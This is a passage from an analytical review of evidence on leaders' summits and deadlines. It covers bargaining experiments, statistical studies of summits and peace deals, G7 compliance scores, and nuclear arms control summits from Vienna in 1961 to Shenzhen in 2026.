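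These conditions partly explain the conflict with the Turkish results. The students there bargained for real money, and each had an argument that made giving way feel unfair. Also, more than 95 per cent of the pairs with ten minutes reached a deal, so a shorter limit could hardly have raised the rate. Time pressure can help more when talks would otherwise make little progress.

Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, compared eight influences on negotiation across more than seventy experiments. Time pressure was among the four strongest, along with how the negotiators had prepared (for example, by planning a strategy with their own team or by studying the issues), how far apart they started, and whether they saw the talks as a contest or a shared problem. Outside observers and the importance of the issues made little difference. The main outcomes were how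 far people yielded and how quickly they settled, so a high score does not mean the deal was good.

Representing a group also had a weak effect on its own, which is surprising because diplomats often blame opinion at home for their inflexibility. But it may change how negotiators react to a deadline. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) reports an experiment that varied both time pressure and whether negotiators had to answer to constituents. It used a game of chicken, in which each side does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do badly if neither yields. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but not when they had constituents. Karagözoğlu and Kocher cite this experiment both as evidence that pressure brings agreement and as evidence that it prevents it, which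 makes sense if the effect depends on whether negotiators have constituents. Presidents nearly always do, so the average result from students acting for themselves probably overstates how much less competitive a deadline will make them.

The effect of time pressure can also fade with practice. Karagözoğlu and Kocher describe an experiment by Matthias Sutter and colleagues in which one person made another a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Responders in a hurry rejected about 60 per cent of offers, compared with 20 per cent for those with plenty of time, but the difference disappeared once people had played several times. Leaders have usually bargained under pressure before, but seldom with each other.

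### Meeting in person

Evidence on personal contact comes mainly from experiments on social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoners' dilemma. In many of these experiments, some groups can talk before they choose and others cannot. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that talking increased cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. If cooperation follows a bell curve, an average person who has talked with their group is more cooperative than roughly 84 per cent of people who have not.

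The benefit was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. This gap matters more for summits than the overall average, because governments already exchange letters and their officials talk constantly. A leaders' meeting adds personal contact to this, so it should help less than it would between strangers who had never communicated. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups than in smaller ones, which is another reason for caution about meetings between two leaders.

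Talking face to face could increase cooperation because people like each other more afterwards, feel bound by their promises, or can tell who means to cooperate. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to separate these three causes. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and roughly 74 per cent of that increase (about 41 points) came from people judging what kind of partner they had and acting accordingly. This supports the view that leaders can learn something about each other's intentions by meeting. But the players had no intelligence services or interpreters and less practice at deception than many leaders, so their success at judging one another may not carry over to summits.

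Research on negotiation, where people must divide something as well as cooperate, gives more mixed results. *Does UNGA Matter?* (Patel 2023), a review of research on face-to-face diplomacy, describes an experiment with 80 students in which those who negotiated business deals electronically did about as well as those who met. A meta-analysis in the same review found more hostility and lower profits when people negotiated online. The meta-analysis deserves more weight than one small experiment, but it compares business deals, where pleasantries may help more than they would in arms control.

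Patel also covers brain-imaging experiments. In one, two people's brain activity synchronized when they talked face to face, but not when they talked by voice alone. In another, people watched videos of actors who lifted boxes and sometimes lied about the weight, and regions linked to emotion became more active when viewers thought an actor was lying. The experiments show that people react differently in person, as diplomats already believed, but not that a leader can reliably tell whether another leader is sincere.

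### Photographs from Singapore

A summit can also affect people who were not there. Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018, after months of threats, and signed a vague statement that led to little. *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict* (Plithides, 2021) reports a large survey experiment in which photographs of the two men together reduced Americans' hostility towards North Korea. The summit had no effect on Trump's approval rating, so greater enthusiasm for the president doesn't seem to explain the change.

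Plithides concludes that meetings with autocratic leaders can reduce public pressure for confrontation. That could help a leader who wants to make concessions but must answer to constituents. A survey cannot show how long this change in opinion lasts once the news turns bad, or whether politicians act on it. The photographs would presumably have had the same effect if the leaders had signed nothing, so friendlier public opinion after a summit is poor evidence that the agreement has substance.

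### Whether anyone keeps the bargain

In most bargaining experiments, nobody can break a deal, because the experimenter pays the players what they agreed and the session then ends. These experiments therefore cannot show whether people honour a hurried bargain less often than an unhurried one.

The social-dilemma experiments come closer. Players who promise to cooperate face no formal penalty if they then choose the selfish option, so their choices show, at least roughly, whether non-binding commitments hold, and many do. In games with several rounds, Balliet found no statistically significant difference between talking beforehand and talking during the game, which suggests that the benefit of talking lasts beyond the first move. The results from He and colleagues are less encouraging about promises themselves, because if about 41 of the 56 points come from reading the partner, only about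 15 remain for promises and for feeling closer to the other person.

Even in these experiments, people keep or break their word within minutes, under the same rules and with the same partner. Druckman reports that a typical bargaining experiment takes no more than two hours, including briefing and questionnaires. The sums are also small. Each Boston game had a total of $1.25 at stake, and students in Turkey earned on average about the price of a week's lunches. Druckman found that the importance of the issues has little effect, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiments could vary importance only within narrow limits. In his simulations, several influences combined in one scenario had stronger effects than the same influences tested one at a time. A summit combines time pressure, publicity and personal contact, so adding up the separate results for each would not give their joint effect.

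A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Pairs would negotiate under randomly assigned long or short deadlines, then play several rounds in which either side could break the deal for a quick gain. If pairs with short deadlines cheated more often on deals of similar depth, this would give experimental support to the common suspicion of last-minute agreements.

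## Statistical studies of summits, hurried settlements and kept promises

Researchers cannot assign summits or deadlines to governments at random, but they can count what followed hundreds or thousands of real ones and compare countries or disputes that are similar in wealth, trade, past conflict and so on. This evidence covers years rather than minutes, and the stakes are real. Selection remains a problem because leaders choose whom to meet and often meet when a deal is already close.

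### What follows a leaders' meeting

American presidents have met other heads of state or government more than 2,000 times since the Second World War. *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity* (Simon, 2012) studied the effects of these meetings at home and abroad. Meetings were associated with a small, short-lived rise in the president's approval rating and a small improvement in relations with the other country. Developing countries whose leaders met the president also traded more with the United States and received more American aid, but did not attract more foreign direct investment.

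The difference between aid and investment makes sense, since governments hand out aid while companies decide where to build factories. This is discouraging for summit promises that depend on private firms. Simon also found stronger effects during the Cold War than afterwards, perhaps because meetings were rarer then. The improvement in relations is small enough that selection could explain it, if presidents mostly visit countries with which relations are already improving.

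Many of those 2,000 meetings were between allies. Druckman and Wallensteen asked whether meetings between rivals reduce armed conflict. For each year, they compared the number of American-Soviet or American-Russian summits with the number of wars that either country was fighting. After the Cold War the numbers rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were about the same for wars in the year before the summits, the same year and the year after. Druckman and Wallensteen concluded that wars prompt leaders to meet but that the meetings do not reduce them.

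The evidence that meetings leave wars unchanged is weak. The leaders met at least once in every year from 1985, so the year after one summit was also the year before another. The "before" and "after" figures are therefore almost the same numbers and could hardly have differed much. None of the wars was between the United States and Russia, and there was no obvious reason for a summit about missiles to end them. The correlations fell when Druckman and Wallensteen shifted the comparison by a further year. They saw this as a possible delayed benefit of summits, but correlations between yearly figures usually fall as the years get further apart.

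Summits were also frequent in years when the UN Security Council passed many resolutions, which need the consent of both governments. Druckman and Wallensteen attribute this to Russia's wars, which seem to have prompted both the meetings and the resolutions, rather than to any benefit from the summits. Their test of this explanation was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and they admit that conflicts might have grown worse without the meetings. They suggest studying the United States and China in the same way.

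### What a visit does for the leaders

Foreign leaders may gain more from a summit than their countries do. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, tracked 1,156 leaders over 6,023 leader-years from 1960 to 2013, recording who met the American president and who lost office. A meeting was associated with a 51 to 70 per cent lower risk of removal, depending on where it took place and how the model was set up. The reduction was larger for coups and other irregular removals than for regular ones, such as election defeats, but coups are rare and the estimate for them is less precise.

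Malis and Smith think visits work by giving information to a leader's opponents. A visit uses up the president's time, and it looks foolish if the other leader falls a month later. Opponents therefore take it as a sign that Washington expects the leader to last, and some of them decide not to attempt a challenge. In the study's model, the president gets a concession worth η if the leader survives, pays ω in time and effort either way, and suffers an embarrassment of λ if the leader falls. If the visit did not itself affect survival, the president should go only when the leader's chance of surviving exceeds

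(ω + λ)/(η + λ)

With a concession worth 5, a cost of 1 and an embarrassment of 3, the president needs to think the leader has a better than even chance. Without the embarrassment, one chance in five would be enough.

The theory therefore also covers which leaders presidents choose to meet. American presidents exchanged visits with Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua in 1967, 1968, 1970 and 1971. The visits stopped as his position weakened, although American aid continued until his fall in 1979. Across the sample, presidents avoided leaders who were old, faced an election or had unrest at home, and favoured countries that already bought American goods and voted with the United States at the UN.

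Malis and Smith tried to separate the effect of a visit from the president's choice of whom to visit by controlling for growth, protests, aid, trade and other signs of strength that outsiders could see. They got consistent results when they used the change in a president's priorities between first and second terms, which has little to do with how secure any foreign leader is. They did more to address this selection problem than the other studies of summits did.

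Their other argument is less persuasive. Visits went with a larger drop in risk when the country was unstable, and they say selection alone would predict the opposite, because it is harder to judge whether leaders of unstable countries will survive. But presidents might visit a leader in trouble only when they have unusually good private information that the leader will survive, and the drop would then be large even if the visit had no effect. The yearly records may also bias the result, because a leader who falls in March cannot visit Washington in October. Visits would therefore go with survival to some extent even if they had no effect.

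If even part of the effect is real, it matters for deals that depend on two particular leaders. In the earlier example of two leaders who might each lose office within a year, the discount factor was slightly too low for their deal to last. If a visit halved one leader's risk of removal, the discount factor would rise from 0.65 to about 0.71 and the deal would hold. But a leader whose job becomes safer by appearing beside an American president has a reason to attend even if the promises mean nothing.

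The visits did bring the United States some return. In the following year, the other country voted slightly closer to it at the UN and bought about 3 to 6 per cent more American goods. *State Visits and International Trade* (Nitsch, 2007) found that visits by the leaders of France, Germany and the United States between 1948 and 2003 typically went with 8 to 10 per cent higher exports. Governments often save commercial contracts for a visit, so it is hard to tell how many the visit created. When Nicolas Sarkozy of France and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya exchanged visits in 2007, for example, the announcements included a Libyan purchase of Airbus aircraft worth 10 billion euros. The estimate of 3 to 6 per cent is the safer guide, because Malis and Smith accounted for how much the two countries already traded.

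### Settlements at the last moment

Labour contracts give better evidence on deadlines than summits do, because the expiry date is in the old contract, which both sides signed before they knew how the next talks would go. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, collected 5,002 negotiations over American contracts from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. They report the share of open negotiations that settled each day, from which one can work out the share of all contracts:

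| When the parties settled | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| Before the old contract expired | 12% |
| On the expiry date | 13% |
| On the following day | 18% |
| Later, after a dispute | 57% |

About 31 per cent of the contracts therefore settled within two days at the deadline. Within a week, the pace had dropped to about 2 per cent of open negotiations a day, and after that it was about 11 per cent a week. An open negotiation was roughly fifteen times as likely to settle on the day after expiry as on an ordinary day a few weeks later.

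More than half of the negotiations still missed the date, possibly because missing it had few consequences. American law lets employees keep working under the old terms, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. Holdouts occurred in 47 per cent of negotiations and strikes in only 10 per cent. Half of the disputes that passed the deadline lasted longer than 37 days. Governments sometimes keep observing a truce after its end date in a similar way, which probably weakens the pressure to replace it. The labour figures cannot prove that continuing under old terms has this effect, because Cramton and Tracy had no comparable set of contracts without the holdout option.

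The sample also leaves out contracts that the parties replaced before the old one expired, so the true share of early settlements was higher than 12 per cent. *The Dynamics of Pretrial Negotiation* (Spier, 1992) presents a theoretical model of lawsuits in which one side knows something the other does not. In the model, many settlements come just before the trial, and many cases still go to court. If each round of talks has a fixed cost, settlements also cluster at the beginning. Cramton and Tracy's figures would leave out part of any such early cluster in the labour talks.

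Settlements of real lawsuits do cluster near the trial date, as in the American civil cases that Gneezy and colleagues cited from a sample by Gerald Williams. The share of those cases that settled on the day of the trial happens to match the share of labour contracts that settled on their expiry date. Spier also considered trial dates that depend on the parties' own choices. Disputes could then reach court even if both sides knew everything relevant, so control over the date does not guarantee a sensible outcome.

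These records confirm that last-minute settlement is common when the stakes are real and the participants are professionals. They are not much help in judging whether agreements between governments last, because courts can enforce a wage contract or legal settlement however late the parties signed it, whereas governments have to rely on each other to keep their word.

### Peace made under pressure

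Peace agreements are more relevant to the question, because the parties can go back to war. Pinfari compared 68 rounds of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Each round received scores between 0 and 1 for time pressure, the intensity of the fighting, the complexity of decision-making and several other conditions. A computer program searched for combinations of conditions that usually accompanied a broad agreement or a durable one. This method, fuzzy-set analysis, suits samples too small for ordinary statistics, but it does not estimate how much each condition matters by itself.

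High time pressure was associated with both broad and limited agreements. The main model produced four combinations of conditions associated with durable agreements. Consistency measures how reliably a combination is associated with durability, and coverage measures how much of the durability in the sample that combination accounts for.

| Combination | Consistency | Coverage | Coverage that no other combination provides |
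|---|---|---|---|
| Painful military stalemate and complex decision-making | 0.85 | 66% | 22% |
| Low-intensity conflict and complex decision-making | 0.82 | 46% | 0% |
| Low-intensity conflict and low time pressure | 0.80 | 36% | 2% |
| Low-intensity conflict and little outside intervention | 0.76 | 31% | 1% |

Pinfari concluded that low time pressure favours lasting agreements, and kept this conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2011. The table supports it only modestly, because time pressure appears in just one combination and the other three already explain nearly everything that one does. The evidence is stronger for complex negotiations, where other models in the thesis also linked durable agreements to low or no time pressure.

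The measure of pressure is also a problem, because only 15 of the 68 rounds involved a mediator openly using a deadline. The score for artificial deadlines mostly reflects the 39 rounds held at summits in a third country, so the finding may be as much about such summits as about deadlines. Mediators also tend to impose a time limit when talks are stuck. If the limit leads to a weak agreement where there would otherwise have been none, agreements made under pressure will have a worse average record, even though the mediator made things no worse. This is hard to check because Pinfari's analysis of durability leaves out talks that failed.

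The case studies give a better idea of how patience might help. New Zealand hosted talks in 1997 on the separatist war in Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, and refused to set deadlines. The rebel factions had time to agree among themselves before they negotiated with the government, and a peace settlement followed in 2001. Pinfari found a similar process behind a 2004 agreement in Casamance, a region of Senegal.

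The 1995 Dayton talks on Bosnia and the 2000 Camp David talks between Israelis and Palestinians complicate this picture. Both were American-led and ended under extreme time pressure. Dayton produced a peace that has held, initially policed by a large NATO force, while Camp David produced no agreement. Pinfari's explanation is that time pressure can break a deadlock over a few well-defined points but cannot settle a dispute in which most of the difficult questions are still open. This agrees with the experiments in which pairs who started far apart were the ones that failed when time was short.

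Other studies examine pressure from outside governments. Virginia Page Fortna argued in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) that ceasefires last longer when they include measures such as demilitarised zones and peacekeepers. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accepted that such measures can help but thought them inadequate if either side expects to get better terms by fighting again. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when third parties had pressed for them. Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had been winning consistently, since both sides then had a clearer idea of what more fighting would bring.

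Kyle Beardsley reached a related conclusion about mediation in *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), using records of international crises. Mediation made agreement more likely and reduced the risk of renewed crisis in the short run, but the peace was more fragile later. A mediator's threats and rewards can make a deal attractive at signing. When the mediator loses interest, the parties are left with terms they might never have accepted otherwise.

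Scott Gartner and Jacob Bercovitch had argued instead in 2006 that mediators get the hardest disputes, so the settlements they arrange would tend to be short-lived even if mediation improved them. The same objection applies to Werner and Yuen, because outsiders may press hardest for a ceasefire in the wars that are most likely to restart. It explains Beardsley's pattern somewhat less well, because one would expect harder cases to do worse from the start, rather than better at first and worse later. The difficulty of the cases could still contribute to the later failures.

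These results do not apply directly to talks between two great powers, where no outsider is strong enough to push both sides into a deal. The closest equivalent to a mediator is a leader who wants an agreement for a particular meeting and overrules officials to get it. Beardsley's argument would then apply to that leader, whose attention may last no longer than a mediator's.

### How well leaders keep their summit promises

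The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, has held a leaders' summit every year since the 1970s, and the larger G20 has done so since 2008. Researchers at the University of Toronto track how well members keep the promises in the final statements. Recent G7 summits have each produced several hundred commitments, and the researchers select about twenty to score. For each one, a country receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The scores usually cover the period from one summit to the next.

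The researchers average the scores and convert them into percentages by adding 1 and dividing by 2. Suppose four of the seven countries fully keep a promise, two make a start and one ignores it. The average is 3/7, or about 0.43, which becomes 71 per cent, although only 57 per cent of the countries kept the promise in full. If all seven had only made a start, the score would be 50 per cent.

On this scale, G7 members have averaged roughly 75 per cent and G20 members about 70. In an earlier study, George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels found that the economic promises G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989 were fulfilled to a degree of just under a third. They looked largely at economic results, such as whether inflation fell as promised, whereas the Toronto researchers give credit for government action. A government can pass a law and still miss its target, so both figures could be right.

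Serial summits reduce the selection problem because leaders meet on schedule whether or not they have anything to announce, but leaders still choose what to promise. A country can score +1 for a budget that its parliament was going to pass anyway. Because the scores include no estimate of what governments would have done without the summit, they measure compliance rather than effect, and an average of 75 per cent is possible even if many promises required little change. The researchers also score only about twenty commitments, picking priorities that may get more attention from governments than the rest.

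*Making G8 Leaders Deliver* (2007), by John Kirton and colleagues, studied health commitments made by the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) and recommended that leaders define them better and set a one-year deadline for delivery. The advice is sensible, but the Toronto scores are a poor way to test it. They cover about a year, so a promise due within a year can earn full marks for a finished result, while one due in a decade can be scored only on its first steps. Leaders may also prefer to set near deadlines for things they already know they can deliver. A fairer test would follow promises of similar difficulty, with and without deadlines, for the same number of years. The Toronto scores do not provide that comparison, so the case for deadlines rests more on outsiders being able to see when a government has missed one.

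Treaties offer a test of whether firmer promises have more effect. Steven Hoffman and colleagues, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Of the design features governments could choose, only enforcement showed potential to improve results in those fields.

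Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of treaties, because the research that Hoffman and colleagues combined tried to estimate what would have happened without them. Its findings still depend on the quality of those estimates. Countries decide which treaties to join, and one that joins a human rights treaty may differ from one that stays out in ways that no researcher has measured. Individual treaties can also succeed even when the average result is disappointing, and a security treaty that prevented a rare disaster would barely show up in yearly statistics.

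Even so, the review gives reason not to assume that a binding text will work where a joint statement would not. It also gives some support to the argument that deep promises need enforcement. Trade treaties may succeed as much because of their subject as because of their drafting. A government that breaks a tariff promise loses something immediately if its partner raises tariffs in return, and exporters on both sides have a reason to complain. Few other promises carry such an immediate penalty. If a government conceals a dangerous accident that it promised to report, its partner could stop reporting its own accidents, but that would make both of them less safe.

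## Nuclear arms control summits from 1961 to 2026

Historians can now read the secret records of several nuclear arms control summits, which show what leaders did in the room in a way that averages over hundreds of meetings cannot. They have also had decades to see what became of the results. The table compares ten meetings by how much officials had prepared, what deadline the leaders faced, what they signed and how long it lasted.

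| Meeting | Preparation | Pressing date | What the leaders signed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1961 | Little | None | Nothing on nuclear arms | – |
| Moscow, 1972 | Over two years of talks, with some points still open | The summit itself, in a US election year | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement | 30 years; five years, then informally |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Two months, mostly on the main numbers | The US defence budget, due in December | Outline of a second SALT treaty | Became a treaty in 1979, never ratified |
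| Geneva, 1985 | Several months | None | Joint statement | Leaders still repeat one sentence |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Under two weeks | None | Nothing | Its numbers reappeared in START I |
| Washington, 1987 | Text finished beforehand | The summit itself | INF Treaty | 31 years |
| Prague, 2010 | Text finished beforehand | START I's expiry, missed by four months | New START | 15 years |
| Singapore, 2018 | Three months, little of it between experts | None | Four-point statement | Little after 2019 |
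| Hanoi, 2019 | A few weeks | None | Nothing | – |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | No arms talks under way | None | Four-point declaration | Too early to say |

The agreements that officials had prepared most thoroughly also lasted longest. Better relations between the countries could explain both, since they make it easier to finish an agreement and to keep it.

### From Vienna to Moscow

John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961 with no nuclear agreement ready to sign. *Amateur Hour* (Borda, 2019), a thesis on the lessons of past summits, notes that people often remember the meeting as a failure. Khrushchev used it to threaten a separate peace treaty with East Germany if the West did not settle the status of Berlin within six months. The Berlin Wall went up in August, and he dropped the deadline in October. In 1963, without a leaders' summit, envoys in Moscow took less than two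 weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty is still in force.

Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972 was much better prepared. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had begun in 1969. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, also negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, often without telling the official American delegation under Gerard Smith. The U.S. State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), which the department's historians based on its secret files, reports that at least five lesser agreements were ready when Nixon left Washington. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, still needed minor work, and the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers, needed much more.

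Smith thought that once governments schedule a summit, a major negotiation tied to it is unlikely to finish before then, which is another example of the deadline effect. He also thought the date put more pressure on Nixon, who was the visitor and faced an election in November. Kissinger was proud that SALT had taken two and a half years, compared with four for the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But that treaty had to suit dozens of countries, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a deadline.

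The bargaining in Moscow was confused. On the second day, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, seemed to accept a ban on any increase in the size of missiles or their silos. Kissinger feared that this might stop the United States from putting several warheads on its Minuteman missiles, so the Americans proposed allowing increases of up to 15 per cent. Smith was in Helsinki because Nixon did not want him to get much credit. His military adviser immediately saw that the proposal would still halt the newest Minuteman programme, and Smith sent a correction. Then the Soviet leadership met and withdrew Brezhnev's concessions. Kissinger later wrote that "heads of government should not negotiate complex subjects."

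The final text limited any increase in silo dimensions, again to 15 per cent. Kissinger didn't realise how much this allowed. A silo 15 per cent wider has about 32 per cent more volume (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32).

Early on 26 May the negotiators stopped with two points unresolved and tentatively postponed the signing until Sunday. Later that morning the Soviets accepted the American position on both, but insisted on signing that evening. The two delegations finished the text on their way from Helsinki, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed copies that contained errors. They signed corrected copies in private the next day.

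Unlike those errors, the terms for submarine missiles did lasting harm. The agreement let the Soviet Union have up to 950 of them if it retired an older missile for each one above 740. Sixty missiles on old diesel submarines did not count unless the Soviets modernised them. In July Kissinger and Dobrynin signed a secret clarification, which was drafted so carelessly that it would have let the Soviets put a new type of missile on those boats without counting it. Nixon had also privately told Brezhnev that he did not plan to go from 656 submarine missiles to the American ceiling of 710.

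A newspaper revealed both documents in 1974. Senator Henry Jackson accused Kissinger of secretly conceding the Soviets an advantage of 124 missiles, counting the 54 that the United States would not build and as many as 70 on the old Soviet submarines. Kissinger satisfied most of his critics, but the suspicion of a sell-out helped opponents of later agreements.

The U.S. State Department historians concluded that the summit had not fundamentally changed the agreements, and blamed the silo problem on Kissinger's limited knowledge rather than on summit bargaining. But his limited knowledge mattered so much because the leaders had left their experts in another city. In Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), arms control analyst Michael Krepon similarly argues that Nixon and Kissinger broke a basic rule by negotiating against a deadline without their own team and translators,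 though he considers the results historic.

The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but both governments continued to observe it. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the Interim Agreement a milestone that also spurred a sizeable build-up of weapons, so the governments could comply with it and still expand their arsenals.

### A missing word after Vladivostok

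Gerald Ford had been president for three months when he met Brezhnev near Vladivostok in November 1974. The draft communiqué contained nothing on SALT, and American officials had told their allies to expect no major announcement. Kissinger advised Ford to settle the basic numbers and stay out of the details.

At Vladivostok, Brezhnev wanted a limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, with a private promise from Ford to build only 2,200. Ford said Congress would not accept unequal numbers. The first session ran past midnight. According to the chapter on Vladivostok in the Reagan Library's files, Brezhnev left the room to consult Moscow, then returned and offered 2,400 for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviets also stopped insisting that American weapons based in Europe count toward the limit.

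This is one of the best-documented cases of a leader making a concession at a summit, though officials had supplied the numbers. Ten days earlier, Kissinger had given Dobrynin a proposal with the same two figures for the last two years of the agreement. Brezhnev decided to drop the unequal limits for the earlier years.

The details that Ford was supposed to avoid then caused years of trouble. In the Los Angeles Times' *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, a nuclear specialist on Ford's staff describes waiting in Washington for a record of what the leaders had agreed. The Soviets wrote a one-page note that counted every "air-to-surface missile" with a range above 600 kilometres towards the 2,400 limit. The Americans had meant to count only ballistic missiles, which neither side carried on aircraft. The Americans planned to put 12 to 20 long-range cruise missiles on each bomber, so a hundred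 bombers could have used up to 2,000 of the 2,400.

Kissinger and his deputy did not add the word "ballistic" when they checked a draft, and the Soviets refused to change the signed version. The specialist blamed carelessness, but the leaders may never have agreed on this point. On the second morning, Ford had offered to count ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and Brezhnev had answered with a rule about missiles in general. If they had not agreed, careful drafting would have exposed the dispute without settling it.

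Ford left office before the treaty was finished. Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* reported that late in the talks under his successor, Jimmy Carter, the Soviet foreign minister was still raising questions about cruise missiles that the Americans thought they had settled. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, more than four years after Vladivostok. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The treaty was never ratified, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986, so it influenced them for longer than the Interim Agreement's formal term.

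### Geneva, Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. They settled no major arms dispute but agreed to speed up the talks and to meet again in Washington and Moscow. They also declared in a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." That declaration has lasted, partly because it does not require any government to take specific action.

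Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, less than two weeks after the meeting was announced. The Americans expected to prepare for a full summit, but the two leaders discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks ended without an agreement because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's planned missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

Officials had meanwhile worked through the night and agreed on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side, the same limits that appeared in the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991. The leaders also came close to a deal on medium-range missiles. In Moscow in February 1987, four months after the summit, Gorbachev stopped making that deal depend on missile defence, which allowed officials to finish the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He had probably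 learned what he could get in return partly at Reykjavik and partly from the negotiations before and after it.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under on-site inspection. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia had therefore probably violated the treaty before it ended. The treaty still had a large effect, because the two countries destroyed a whole class of their weapons and did without it for most of three decades.

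### Deadlines written into treaties

START I's fifteen-year term was due to end on 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia could have extended it but wanted a new treaty with different terms. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev told their officials in April 2009 to negotiate a replacement. In July they agreed that the new limit would be between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads, but the negotiators did not finish the treaty by the December deadline.

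The day before the treaty expired, Obama and Medvedev promised to keep acting in its spirit. The promise made the lapse less dangerous, but inspections still lost their legal basis and resumed only in 2011. The two presidents settled some of the remaining disputes themselves, by telephone or alongside other meetings, and signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

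New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired and two weeks after Joe Biden became president. Before the pandemic they carried out eighteen inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, but Vladimir Putin stopped inspectors' access in 2023. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* reports that Russia nevertheless stayed within the limits. It did so for three years without allowing the inspections meant to verify compliance.

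The next deadline produced no agreement. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides informally keep to New START's limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

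The expiry date was as firm in 2026 as in 2009, but the two governments no longer wanted similar treaties. Washington now wanted one that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal, and China refused to take part. A deadline can make governments hurry without making them want the same agreement. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the two sides had still not begun talks by September, and that the Kremlin's spokesman said they would need long negotiations between experts.

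### Singapore and Hanoi

Trump agreed in March 2018 to meet Kim Jong Un, cancelled in May and reversed that decision about a week later. In Singapore, North Korea promised to "work toward" complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula. The summit statement didn't define denuclearisation, set a timetable or explain how it would be verified. Its most practical commitment was to return the remains of American soldiers from the Korean War, and North Korea handed over 55 boxes that July. North Korea also stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but it had announced this before the summit. The pause on long-range missile tests lasted until 2022.

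At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex in return for relief from the most damaging UN sanctions. Trump refused and left early. Officials from the two countries had met in the weeks before, but the North Koreans had little authority to discuss the nuclear programme. Kim then gave Washington until the end of the year to change its approach, and the deadline passed without a deal.

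*Reflecting on Face-to-Face Diplomacy with Kim Jong-un* (Krasnyak, 2019) argued that a summit can be useful without an agreement if it deals with the disagreements and ways to reduce them. Reykjavik supports this, but American and Soviet delegations were already negotiating in Geneva and could use what their leaders had discussed. Hanoi lacked comparable negotiations, and when American and North Korean officials met in Sweden in October 2019, their talks broke down within a day.

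### Did the leaders do the work?

Krasnyak cites Nixon's meetings with Brezhnev and Reagan's with Gorbachev as proof that leaders can break deadlocks. The archives partly support her. U.S. State Department historians credited the six summits of 1972 to 1979 with resolving a "limited number" of deadlocks, including secondary points in Moscow and the equal totals at Vladivostok. Leaders also overruled their own governments. When the terms on submarine missiles leaked during the Moscow summit and the American military objected, Nixon decided to go ahead even if the Pentagon opposed him, which an official could not have done.

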